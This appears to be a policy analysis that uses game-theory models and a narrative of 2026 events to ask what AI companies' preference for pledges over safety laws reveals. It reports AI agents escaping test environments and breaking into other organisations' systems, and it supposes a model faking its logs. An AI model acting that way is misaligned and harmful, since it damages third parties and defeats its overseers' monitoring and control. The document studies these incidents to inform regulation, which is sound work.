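A pledge does not solve this problem, because each company still gains by breaking it. If both promise to make the safety effort and one breaks its word, that company's payoff rises from 1 to 2 and the other's falls from 1 to −1. A worried company should therefore distrust a pledge that either can break, and want a law that binds both and carries a serious penalty. A company gains 1 by breaking the law, so if offenders have a one-in-five chance of punishment, the fine must be more than 5 to deter them, which is more than the safety effort costs. A company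 in this position ought to complain that SB 53's fines are too low.

Now let *d* be 0.01. If both companies make the effort, the chance of catastrophe falls by two percentage points. That reduction is worth 2 to each company, but the effort still costs each of them 3. The law would leave each company 1 worse off, so a company that cares only about its own losses should oppose it, even though it would make catastrophe less likely.

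In general, a company makes the effort without a law if *dL* is greater than *c*, and wants a law binding both companies if 2*dL* is greater than *c*. With these costs, companies need no law if *d* is above 0.03 and don't want one if it is below 0.015. In between, they want the effort but won't make it unless something binds them both. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a review of mathematical work on collective behaviour, describes a similar three-way split in a more elaborate model of an AI race. In that model, regulation is needed only in the middle region, where safe conduct is better for everyone but competition does not favour it. In an earlier model of this kind, from *To regulate or not* (2019), disaster strikes the careless developer itself, which gives a company more reason for care than it has when its rivals share the damage.

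### What opposition reveals

These sums depend on how much the law would reduce the chance of catastrophe, not on how high that chance is to begin with. One executive might put the chance at 25 per cent and think the law would lower it to 23. Another might put it at 4 per cent and think the law would eliminate it. With the costs above, the first executive's company loses 1 from the law and the second's gains 1. The more frightened executive therefore opposes the law while the calmer one supports it, and an observer who judged their fears by their lobbying would wrongly conclude that the second was more afraid.

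Opposition therefore shows only that a company expects the law to do it more harm than good. The company may think the risk is small, so that a law could do little to reduce it. But it may also think that the law would not work, that compliance would be very expensive, or that an important rival would escape it.

A law that costs little to comply with leaves fewer of these possibilities open. If compliance costs 0.1 rather than 3, a company should oppose the law only if it thinks that effort by both companies would cut the chance of catastrophe by less than a tenth of a percentage point, or if it sees some other drawback. SB 53 is therefore a better test than SB 1047, because it costs little to comply with and is close to the pledges.

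The size of *L* matters as well. If the company is worth 100, an executive who counts his own life and his children's might put *L* at 1,000. Even with *d* at 0.01, the law would then be worth 20 to him and cost 3. This supports the critics, because someone who minds extinction as much as most people do can hardly oppose a law because of its cost unless he thinks it would achieve almost nothing. But an executive does not decide alone, and shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a company might oppose a law that its chief executive would privately welcome.

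A company's silence about a proposed law is even harder to interpret than its opposition. In the first example, the law is worth 1 to each company. A campaign that raised the law's chance of passing by 30 percentage points would be worth only 0.3 to the company that paid for it, and its rival would benefit just as much without paying. A company that fears catastrophe may therefore keep quiet, hoping someone else will lobby.

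### What economists' models of the race add

The example so far assumes that safety effort costs a company the same whatever its rival does. In a race, part of the cost is business lost to a rival that does not slow down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that delays a model for more testing and loses market share to a less cautious competitor. Suppose that testing accounts for 1 of the original cost of 3, and lost customers for the other 2. A law that slows both companies equally removes the cost of lost customers. Even with *d* at 0.01, the law is then worth 2 to each company and costs it 1, so a company that opposed the law under the earlier assumption should now support it.

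Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, made the general case for this kind of cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that competition can push companies to spend less on safety than the companies themselves would like. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive for drug companies. Regulation can prevent companies from underinvesting in safety or make it more expensive to do so. A company that expects to gain from cooperation should be willing to spend money on arrangements that secure it.

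However, the paper also discusses self-regulation, and warns that national rules might lead countries to compete for AI companies by regulating less, because the companies can move fairly easily. Companies can also underinvest in safety for reasons other than a race. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a company supplying a model to other firms may spend less on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits, because it doesn't get the full benefit of what it spends.

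Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the gain from a common rule. In the model, three equal laboratories each decide how much of their computing to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. Without a common rule, the laboratories in the main scenario spend half their computing on capability research, get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The common rule that best serves the laboratories' own combined interests lengthens that period to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

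If only one laboratory slows to that pace, the others slow a little and the chance falls to 57 per cent. This fall is 27 per cent of the improvement the common rule would bring. A voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. Gan therefore expects that the September 2026 accord, which sets no penalties and no speed limit, will not slow the race.

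The 75 per cent figure comes from another group's scenario, not from data. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, the common rule still cuts it to about 4 per cent. But the model leaves out foreign rivals and assumes each laboratory keeps a constant pace, so it is better evidence that profit-seeking companies could want a common limit than of how much that limit would reduce the risk.

It also gives a worried company a legitimate reason to find some safety laws inadequate. In Gan's model, when every laboratory has to devote a quarter of its computing to safety instead of a twentieth, the laboratories race harder, and the risk falls only from 75 to about 54 per cent. With the same share for safety and a speed limit that applies to all of them, it falls to about 4 per cent. A company could therefore reasonably object that SB 53 does not limit speed, but that objection supports a stronger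 law.

Some models suggest that very frightened companies might not need a law to hold them back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If their technology gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the danger is low, both race. When it is moderate, either racing or restraint can be stable. When it is high, only restraint is stable, because the leading firm would rather wait for safety research to catch up, even if no government forces it to.

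That result depends on both firms facing the same danger and being able to see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a time and build up a lead. So an executive who opposes a law because he expects mutual fear to restrain companies should still want rules that reveal what they have built internally.

The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a related conclusion, mainly about the United States and China. When risk is low, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but when risk is higher, it becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side is happy to hold back as long as it is sure the other will.

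The two-company example becomes a stag hunt if one careless developer is enough to cause the catastrophe. Effort by one company then achieves nothing, while effort by both still cuts the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points. A company that makes the effort alone loses 3. If both make it, each gains 1, and neither has a reason to cheat, because cheating would reduce its gain to 0. Askell and colleagues' rule for such choices is to cooperate if doing so has the higher expected value, given how likely the other side is to cooperate. By this rule, a company should make the effort if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will too.

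In that situation, a company that fears catastrophe could sincerely prefer a pledge to a law. But the pledge would need to include inspections, since an unchecked promise is unlikely to make the company 75 per cent sure that its rivals will comply. The White House and Seoul commitments gave no company a way to inspect its rivals.

Racing to build advanced AI is weak evidence that a company does not fear catastrophe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to have negative value. Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so the firm may as well stay in and hope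 to win. Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve this pressure, and not only out of public spirit.

### A third company outside the law

In OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom, Lehane wrote that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from rules that burdened American competitors with inconsistent standards. To see when this is a good reason to oppose a law, we can add to the first example, with *d* reset to 0.02, a foreign company that makes no safety effort and that American law cannot reach.

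| What the law does | Calculation | Result for each American company |
|---|---|---|
| Binds the two American companies, and the foreign one carries on as before | 4 − 3 | +1 |
| Binds the two American companies, and the foreign one takes business worth 2 from each | 4 − 3 − 2 | −1 |
| Binds the two American companies, and the foreign one's faster progress adds two points to the chance of catastrophe | 4 − 3 − 2 | −1 |
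| Binds all three companies | 6 − 3 | +3 |

An unbound rival makes the law a bad bargain only if the law shifts enough business or technical progress to that rival to outweigh the law's benefit. A law that delays every new model by six months might do that. One that mainly requires a company to publish and follow its safety rules probably wouldn't, unless following them takes a long time.

An agreement binding all three companies is worth three times as much to an American company as a national law is in the best case. Some companies should therefore want the agreement but reject the national law, even when that law shifts nothing abroad. For example, when *d* is 0.012, each company loses 0.6 under a law that binds two companies but gains 0.6 under a rule that binds all three. So a company that sincerely opposes a national law because of China should be keen on an international one.

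### Testing the reasons a company might give

Any company can give a good reason for opposing a safety law, so its other actions are the useful evidence. If a company worried about catastrophe sincerely holds one of the usual objections, that objection should lead it to do something else that a company merely avoiding regulation would rather not do.

The first reason is that a law might lock in untested measures too early. This worry has some merit. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. It proposes instead that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and that third parties judge whether the argument is good enough. A company with this worry should propose a bill that requires this, or one that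 requires regular review of the tests.

A company that fears catastrophe could also ask the state to enforce the promises that companies write for themselves. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), which uses another race model, finds that punishing all risk-taking can leave society worse off. It finds better results when developers may choose whether to make a binding commitment and face sanctions only if they break it. If a company objects to a bill of this kind because the measures are untested, the objection is hard to believe, since companies would have written those measures themselves.

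The effort a company puts into developing the missing science of measurement is also evidence of what it believes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules specified preemption of state law far more fully than the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Preemption is easier to draft than rules that depend on unsettled science, and the institute accepts that much of the remaining work falls to policymakers. Still, a company worried mainly about bad measurement would probably have said more about how to improve it.

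A company that complains of conflicting state rules should be able to name two duties that it can't obey at once. If one state requires incident reports within 15 days and another within 72 hours, the difference is a nuisance but not a conflict, because a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. A sincere company would also support a federal law with comparable duties. Amodei met this test in 2025. He wrote that he was "sympathetic" to worries about inconsistent laws and competition with China, but he called a ten-year freeze on state rules "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency standard, as *In 10 years, all bets are off* reported.

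Distrust of regulators is also reasonable. Askell and colleagues note that officials who can't assess how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient. A worried company should help them improve by supporting larger budgets for testing bodies, offering to pay fees towards those budgets, and sharing its methods. It could also help create independent assessors. Anthropic has argued that wider outside review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replied that if Anthropic committed to working with such organisations, people would have a reason to set them up.

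A company that thinks officials will never be good enough at overseeing AI can suggest someone else to do it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers requiring frontier developers to buy catastrophe insurance, which insurers would sell only to developers that took minimum precautions. Insurers have their own money at stake, although none could pay for a disaster that killed most of its customers.

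Opposing a statute doesn't protect a company from clumsy officials, either. LawAI, a legal research organisation, warns about the government using powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company affected. It wants legislation to fix this as soon as possible. An executive who fears arbitrary treatment might do better to ask for a law that limits officials' powers and gives companies a right of appeal.

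A company that opposes a bill because of China can support its objection with actions that cost it money. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He also said that Anthropic had stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they are based. Turning away paying customers is better evidence of concern than a paragraph in a letter. A company with the same concern should also want strict rules to stop Chinese rivals from stealing model weights, even in a bill it otherwise opposes.

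Such a company should also want talks with China. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. A company could fund research on verification before any treaty exists. It should also be able to explain how dropping a particular rule would make the country safer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions whether giving up regulation to win an AI race is likely to bring large gains in national security.

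Finally, a company might say that liability discourages disclosure. Suppose that reporting a flaw would cost it 10 in damages, while a flaw it hides has a one-in-five chance of being discovered and costing the same. Hiding the flaw then costs only 2 on average. A law could make reporting cheaper than hiding by adding a fine of more than 40 for discovered concealment, or by limiting the use of safety reports in lawsuits. If that limit cut the cost of reporting to 1, no fine would be needed.

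Something similar can happen under a voluntary scheme. According to GovAI, Anthropic's earlier policy required such expensive precautions at its higher danger thresholds that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. A sincere company would ask for protection for its reports and accept heavy penalties for hiding a flaw. It would have no reason to ask for protection from liability for the catastrophe itself, which the Illinois bill SB 3444 offered.

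Some of these actions commit a company to little, because it can propose a better bill knowing that the bill will never pass. Stronger evidence comes from how the company responds when legislators meet its objection, and whether it spends money or gives up business in the meantime. GovAI applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic in early 2026. It argued that if Anthropic could not keep its promise to pause because its rivals would race ahead, Anthropic should have been pressing hard for stronger regulation. GovAI thought Anthropic was taking some steps in that direction but doing less than its own argument required.

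## Why did some companies ask for binding rules in 2026, and what does it show?

When GovAI made that argument in early 2026, the danger was still mostly a forecast. Over the summer, models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments, and some entered other people's computer systems. By September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was calling on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI was asking Congress for binding rules, eighteen months after it had offered the White House cooperation on a "purely voluntary" basis.

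During these months the same executives received new evidence of danger, so comparing what they asked for before and after is the nearest thing to an experiment in this dispute. The comparison is messy because a congressional election, lawsuits over the incidents and Anthropic's sale of shares to the public all happened in the same half-year, and each gave somebody a reason other than fear to want rules.

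### What the models did

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems and carried out the whole attack by itself. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI had told the agents to hack as part of a test, but not to leave the test environment, according to KQED.

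Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed escapes of their own. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into someone else's systems without permission, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI started to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

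The incidents are strong evidence that a model working on a task may do things its developer neither asked for nor noticed. They are much weaker evidence about the risk from pathogens, and nobody is known to have died. An executive could become far more afraid of runaway hacking agents while barely changing his estimate of the chance of extinction.

On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. So some of OpenAI's staff already believed what the break-in is supposed to have taught the company. The break-in gave its leaders evidence that was harder to dismiss,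 but the public had the same evidence within days, which makes it difficult to separate the leaders' private alarm from public pressure.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI first restricted its own training. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Other research and customer products continued. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that tighter security meant "great cost and delays to frontier research".

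On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law OpenAI had tried to avoid a year earlier by requesting a safe harbour. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the team's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". Developers would have to monitor for serious incidents while training or evaluating a model, and maintain stronger defences against hacking throughout its development. The monitoring duty directly addresses what went wrong in July, when SB 53 required no report because nobody was hurt.

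However, OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covered only conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. A model that copied itself around its developer's own servers, or faked its logs there, would not count. Neither change would raise the maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

The request was also fairly cheap for OpenAI, which had already paid for some of the extra security. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if California failed to require it. This omission is odd, because a company convinced that such monitoring prevents break-ins could do it without a law. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers still had time to act.

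Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had followed OpenAI's lobbying in 2025, found its talk of having supported SB 53 "a little funny". But he welcomed the request, because he thought the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release was still new to legislators, and that it helped for them to hear it from OpenAI. He seems right, because whatever OpenAI's motive, it had conceded that such models can be dangerous, and other developers will now find this harder to dispute.

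OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised to push for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", meaning rules that depend on what a model can do. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation gates, which are tests a model must pass before release. Lehane also announced support for more state legislation, including the four California bills, and said OpenAI would keep backing state laws until Congress acted. Later that month, the company endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would make developers submit their technology to outside reviewers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

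On paper, this almost completely reverses Lehane's offer of March 2025. It is much closer to what Sam Altman asked the Senate for in 2023.

A gate before deployment could be expensive. If a new model will bring in a tenth of the hypothetical developer's revenue of $50 billion a year, each week of waiting at the gate would cost the developer about $96 million in sales. Yet the gate would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing both models involved and had not deployed one of them. The narrower request to California was more useful against that danger.

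Lehane went further in a Guardian interview, saying a national law should include a pause mechanism. He expected such a law in early 2027, after a new Congress arrived. But he saw much of the threat as coming from other developers' models, many of them Chinese and free to download, which he thought were only months behind. "You're going to need to have really superior models to fend them off," he said. That fear is a reason to regulate, but also a reason for OpenAI to build faster, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would accept a law that slowed it down.

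### What Amodei asked for

Anthropic had to change its position less, because in June, before the incidents became public, it had already proposed a federal law that would require independent testing and let the government block a dangerous release. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI development in September, and that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him.

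In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out the legislation he wanted. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, whereas the June proposal had dealt with the release of models. A developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

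The wait burdens Anthropic more than any other item. Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every six months and immediately uses each one to develop the next. If the wait is added to that cycle, each cycle takes eight or nine months, and progress that would have taken three years takes four or more. The wait resembles the shared speed limit in Gan's model, which reduced risk in that model far more than a rule about spending on safety did.

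It also goes some way towards answering GovAI, because the delay would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

Amodei opposes a general pause, so his plan would space the models out but set no level of capability at which anyone had to stop. The 90-day wait could end without anyone being satisfied that the model was safe. If the evaluators were still unsure, the next training run would go ahead unless officials were willing to use their power to block it. An American statute also would not apply to Chinese laboratories, which is the objection Anthropic's critics and rivals would be most likely to raise.

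### 29 September 2026

Less than three weeks after Lehane's appeal to Congress, six technology executives met with President Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary agreement. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this agreement.

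The agreement goes by two names. Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as does Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does Londono (2026) in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Both names seem to come from the White House, and both refer to the same page of terms, which Trump published on his Truth Social network with a second page of signatures. The first name matches the language Trump used that day, when he also signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). His preferred substitute was "super intelligence".

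In the accord, the signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developer intends) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
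2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord is better in substance than its reception suggested. Its first layer deals directly with break-ins like those of the summer, and it applies both after a model's release and before it, the period where SB 53 is weakest. The accord also provides for an outside auditor, which SB 53 does not require. But none of the four layers sets a threshold at which a company must stop, or requires it to tell the public what the auditor finds. If a board committee read an alarming report and did too little about it, it would not have to answer to anyone outside the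 company.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but announced no means of enforcing it. Asked about people who misuse AI, he told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with them. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to pursue a company for breaking a public promise. Trump defended self-policing by saying it is "very hard" for somebody to come in and get into such complex models, but the accord's third layer depends on an outside auditor being able to do so.

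Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The accord says it may eventually make sense to codify its measures in laws or regulations, and the companies commit to them regardless. This is considerably weaker than the White House text of 2023, which presented a law as expected and not just possible.

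On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have required developers to provide access to a new model 45 days before releasing it. He asked for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner planned to continue but expected Congress to be away until after the elections of 3 November.

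None of the six signatories appears to have endorsed Warner's bill in public. That counts slightly against OpenAI and Anthropic, because both were asking for compulsory testing and the bill required a period of access. But OpenAI had endorsed a different measure, and a company may have good reasons to prefer one draft to another. The bill need not have been very costly, because its 45-day access period might not have delayed a release if it ran alongside the developer's own final tests. A delay of the full 45 days would have cost the hypothetical developer about $600 million in sales.

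The bill had poor prospects even without the accord. Trump opposed federal legislation, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told reporters that agreement on AI was "elusive" and that technical progress had made earlier legislative proposals obsolete. The accord coincided with the bill, which fits the theory that companies made pledges to forestall law. But the companies gave up little in the accord, and they did not need to give up much to prevent a law that was already so unlikely.

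The signatures are therefore poor evidence of what each executive wanted. As in 2023, executives could sign whether they wanted a law or feared one. Amodei signed and stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg, whose company had spent tens of millions of dollars on super PACs, also called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as sufficient, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

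The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, outsiders can tell if a company breaks a promise to hire an auditor by a set date, which they could not do for most of the commitments made in 2023.

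### Did the executives become more afraid?

People have explained the requests for binding rules in several ways, and each explanation predicts somewhat different conduct.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The executives became more afraid | Requests follow the incidents, address what went wrong, and come with costly changes inside the company |
| Their fears stayed the same and the politics changed | Requests follow the prospects for legislation, and began to shift before July |
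| Share sales and lawsuits made rules useful | Companies nearest to a listing or a trial ask first, and want limits on their liability |
| The rules would burden rivals | Companies ask for measures that they can afford and competitors can't |

OpenAI's conduct in August fits the fear explanation rather well. Its request to California closely matched the failure, and it held back its largest reinforcement learning run, which a company interested only in appearances would have been reluctant to do. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI advertises how frighteningly capable its unreleased models are and then takes credit for slowing them down. A two-week pause might serve as advertising, but holding back the biggest training run indefinitely is an expensive way to get the same publicity.

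But OpenAI had started to move toward binding rules before July. It supported the Illinois law in May, including the yearly audit, and it welcomed much of the House draft that came out in June. The incidents can't have caused either decision unless OpenAI's leaders already understood the irregular activity that the company had noticed in May. The incidents probably sped up a change that was already under way.

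Changing politics explains OpenAI's record since 2023 more easily than changing beliefs do. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, when the White House and Congress were receptive. In 2025, under a new administration that disliked regulation, he warned against ill-considered rules and his company offered voluntary cooperation. In 2026, with three state laws passed and the public alarmed, OpenAI wanted mandatory testing. If belief alone explained these shifts, Altman's fear would have had to fade by 2025 and return in 2026. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that "you can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," noting that some of the companies now requesting regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

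Politics does not explain everything. A company that simply followed whoever held power would not have asked for mandatory federal rules in September 2026, when the president opposed them. OpenAI must have been thinking of the states and the next Congress, as Lehane's forecast of a law in early 2027 suggests. The two explanations are compatible, because the incidents also changed the politics. Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks on 3 August, eighteen days before OpenAI made its own request. By then, a company would have wanted to be seen asking for stronger rules whether it was frightened or merely prudent.

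Anthropic is a simpler case because its requests had been growing for two years, and by November 2026 it wanted government to have the power to forbid a training run. Amodei had written in August 2024 that serious misuse might be one to three years away. He asked for more as that period ran out, as you would expect if he believed his forecast.

### Shares and lawsuits

Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale leaked in late September. Basu reports that it laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weaker evidence of what the company's executives believe than its omission would have been. A company that sells shares has to disclose serious risks or face lawsuits from investors, so its lawyers have good reason to include even the risks its executives doubt.

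Regulation could help a company in this position. Anthropic mentioned "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus and said it was unclear which laws applied to harm from chatbots. OpenAI was already facing a class action over the Hugging Face attack, as well as the states' suits. A developer that has followed a detailed safety statute can cite its compliance in court as evidence of reasonable care, and investors may pay more for shares in a company whose legal duties are written down.

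If this were the main motive, the companies should have asked for protection along with the duties. OpenAI did support protection in April, when it backed the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for mass deaths. But the testing, assessment, reporting and gates it wanted from Congress in September are all duties. Amodei's proposals fit the explanation even less well. He published them the month Anthropic listed its shares, and they included a government power to block training, which most investors would not want for a company whose value depends on its next model.

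The timing of OpenAI's plans doesn't support this explanation much either. Altman said on 29 September that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". We might expect a company that wanted rules to reassure the stock market to hurry to list after asking for them. But OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it could wait, and those investors may have wanted reassurance too.

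### Would the rules burden rivals?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry or its leading companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, raised a similar concern about OpenAI's request to California. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and committees could form a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might also be necessary.

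Binding rules can favour large companies, because some compliance costs are the same for developers of any size. Suppose that monitoring models throughout training costs each developer $100 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 10 per cent for one that brings in $1 billion, perhaps enough to make it give up on frontier models.

But the rules that OpenAI wanted to strengthen apply mainly to companies with revenue above $500 million, and it did not ask California to lower that figure. Its main competitors, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, can all afford monitoring. Kimura's warning would apply more strongly if legislators later extended the duties to smaller companies. Anthropic's June proposal is more open to this criticism, since its rules would start at a tenth of the computing threshold in the state laws and so cover more developers,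 although a lower threshold also makes sense if smaller models are becoming dangerous.

The compulsory wait does not fit Sacks's theory well. It applies to a developer that has just produced a much stronger model, usually a leader, and gives everyone behind some time to catch up. A leader trying to shut out its rivals would be unlikely to choose that rule. It might accept the rule to make sure no rival overtook it by taking risks, but then it would be asking for protection against recklessness, which is the purpose of a safety law.

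### The companies that asked for less

Meta is the best comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic because it also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment. It signed the accord but does not appear to have asked for a binding law, so an incident alone was not enough to make a company want regulation. Zuckerberg had played down the danger for years, while Altman and Amodei had both signed the statement on extinction. The events of the summer may have mostly moved people who were already worried. The companies were also exposed to different risks, which could explain the difference. OpenAI's break-in was the most notorious incident and brought it the most legal trouble, while strict rules would threaten Meta's long-standing interest in giving its models away.

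Google had no comparable incident that is publicly known. Hassabis had called for regulation of frontier models by July and supported Amodei's appeal in September, but Google does not seem to have endorsed a particular bill. One Google DeepMind employee, who was among the 1,134 people in the industry who had asked Washington in July for a way to slow the race, told Dixit that the escapes were a wake-up call. Even after OpenAI's pause, this employee still thought governments needed to be involved, because only the leading companies can risk slowing down.

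Nvidia's position reveals the least about its beliefs. It sells the chips on which other companies train their models, so a law that slowed training would reduce its sales. Huang said at the White House that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If he is right, nobody needs a law that trades one for the other. Both this view and Nvidia's commercial interest give him reason to oppose such a law, so his conduct can't show which of them he acts on.

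Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of the others, and he too backed the call to slow down. "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" the DeepMind employee asked. Musk loses nothing by supporting a voluntary slowdown if the leading laboratories slow down and xAI uses the time to catch up. A law would remove that option, so his endorsement of SB 1047 in 2024 is better evidence of his fears than anything he signed or supported in the autumn of 2026.

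## How strongly does the choice of pledge over law count as evidence of belief?

Other companies' conduct, like Nvidia's, fits more than one motive. Economists have argued since the 1930s about how to infer what people want or think from what they do. Their work offers little support for inferring an executive's beliefs from his company's lobbying, but it does allow a weaker conclusion.

### From choices to wants and beliefs

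The economist Paul Samuelson started revealed preference theory in 1938. At the time, economists explained purchases by "utility", roughly the satisfaction a buyer gets, which nobody knew how to measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that Samuelson wanted to work from observable choices alone. An observer would watch one shopper choose at many prices and incomes, assume that she chose consistently, and work out what she would buy in other circumstances.

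Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, calls this "more a thought experiment than a practical proposal", because researchers rarely see one person make enough choices. The problem is much worse with AI companies. OpenAI responded to SB 1047 once, and by the time of SB 53, the duties, the president and the technology had all changed. Economists who model shopping also usually assume that the buyer knows all the relevant facts about the goods, but nobody knows how much a safety law would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

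Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that people do not always choose what they prefer. In his example, two prisoners each want the shortest possible sentence for themselves and would get it by confessing. If both keep quiet out of loyalty to a code, an observer will wrongly conclude that each cares about the other's sentence. A company may similarly sign a pledge out of courtesy, because the president has invited it to and all its competitors are signing, and an observer would then be wrong to infer that it prefers pledges.

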